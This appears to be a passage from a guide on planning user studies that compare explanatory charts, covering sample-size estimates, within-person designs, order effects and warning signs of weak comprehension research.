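Halving the difference to be detected roughly quadruples the number of people needed. Detecting a difference between 75% and 70% takes about 1,250 people per chart, while detecting one between 75% and 55% takes only about 85. The loan study estimated that 35 to 68 people per display would be enough and recruited 75, but its displays were very different. Two sensible bar charts of the same five contributions would probably differ much less, so comparing them would take more people.

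Comparing charts by total score takes fewer people than comparing them by a single question, because a total contains more information about each person. In the Medicaid survey by Durand and colleagues, scores had a standard deviation of about 28% of the maximum. With the same spread, about 125 people per chart would be enough to detect a 10-point difference in the average score. But a total can hide the result that matters, since a chart that helps readers understand order but harms their understanding of direction could leave the average unchanged. The designer should choose the main question before collecting any data. Direction is a good choice for A because readers who get it wrong take the explanation to mean the opposite.

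Here, 325 is the number of people. Asking 65 people about five patients each would also produce 325 answers, but those answers would provide much less information, because someone who misreads one chart will probably misread the next.

A large online test is not very expensive. Xuan and colleagues paid each participant £2.75 for a session of about 15 minutes, so testing 975 people would cost about £2,700, plus the recruitment platform's fees.

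### When each person reads both charts

A study can also save money by having everyone read both charts. Each person's answers on one chart are then compared with their own answers on the other, so differences in schooling or skill largely cancel out.

For a single question, only people who get it right with one chart and wrong with the other help show which chart is better. Suppose 17.5% are right only with the better chart and 7.5% only with the worse one, which again gives a gap of 10 points. The study then needs about 195 people in total instead of 650. It needs more if people's answers to the two charts are less closely related, but about 330 are enough even if the answers are unrelated.

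The second chart should show a different patient, or readers will remember that patient A's risk was 24%. Half the participants should see one chart first, and half the other. Xuan and colleagues used a new disease as well as a new patient for every explanation, and found that scores did not rise as participants progressed.

In the house-price study by Collaris and colleagues, readers' scores rose for the chart they saw second, especially when it was the force plot, so averaging over both positions would have made the force plot look easier than it is for a newcomer. Balancing the order doesn't remove this problem if readers learn more from one chart than from the other. For example, a person who starts with the diverging bar chart learns that some factors lower the risk and may then look for them in the pie, while a person who starts with the pie gets no such help with the bar chart.

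The designer can check whether reading one chart affected answers about the next by comparing only the answers about the first chart each person saw. But with 195 people, this leaves fewer than 100 per chart, too few to detect a 10-point difference reliably. Having each person read both charts suits an app that people will open every week, but for a letter that patients read once, separate groups are worth the extra cost.

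### Signs of a weak study

Designers who rely on other people's research can look for the same problems in it:

- The authors report votes or ratings as comprehension. The "comprehension" scores for the diabetes app are an example. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) is clearer about what it measures. Explanations written by a language model raised "perceived understanding" by about 0.35 points on a five-point scale, which is a gain in how well people felt they understood.
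- Several things changed at once. If one group sees a red and green pie with text and another sees red and blue bars without it, a difference between them could come from the shape, the colours or the text.
- All the participants are graduates, as in the house-price study.
- There is no pie chart among the displays, as in the loan and house-price studies, so the results cannot support a claim about pies.
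- The authors treat "no significant difference" as proof that two charts are equally good. With 20 people per chart, 75% correct against 65% would usually count as no significant difference. The confidence interval shows how large a difference the study could have missed.
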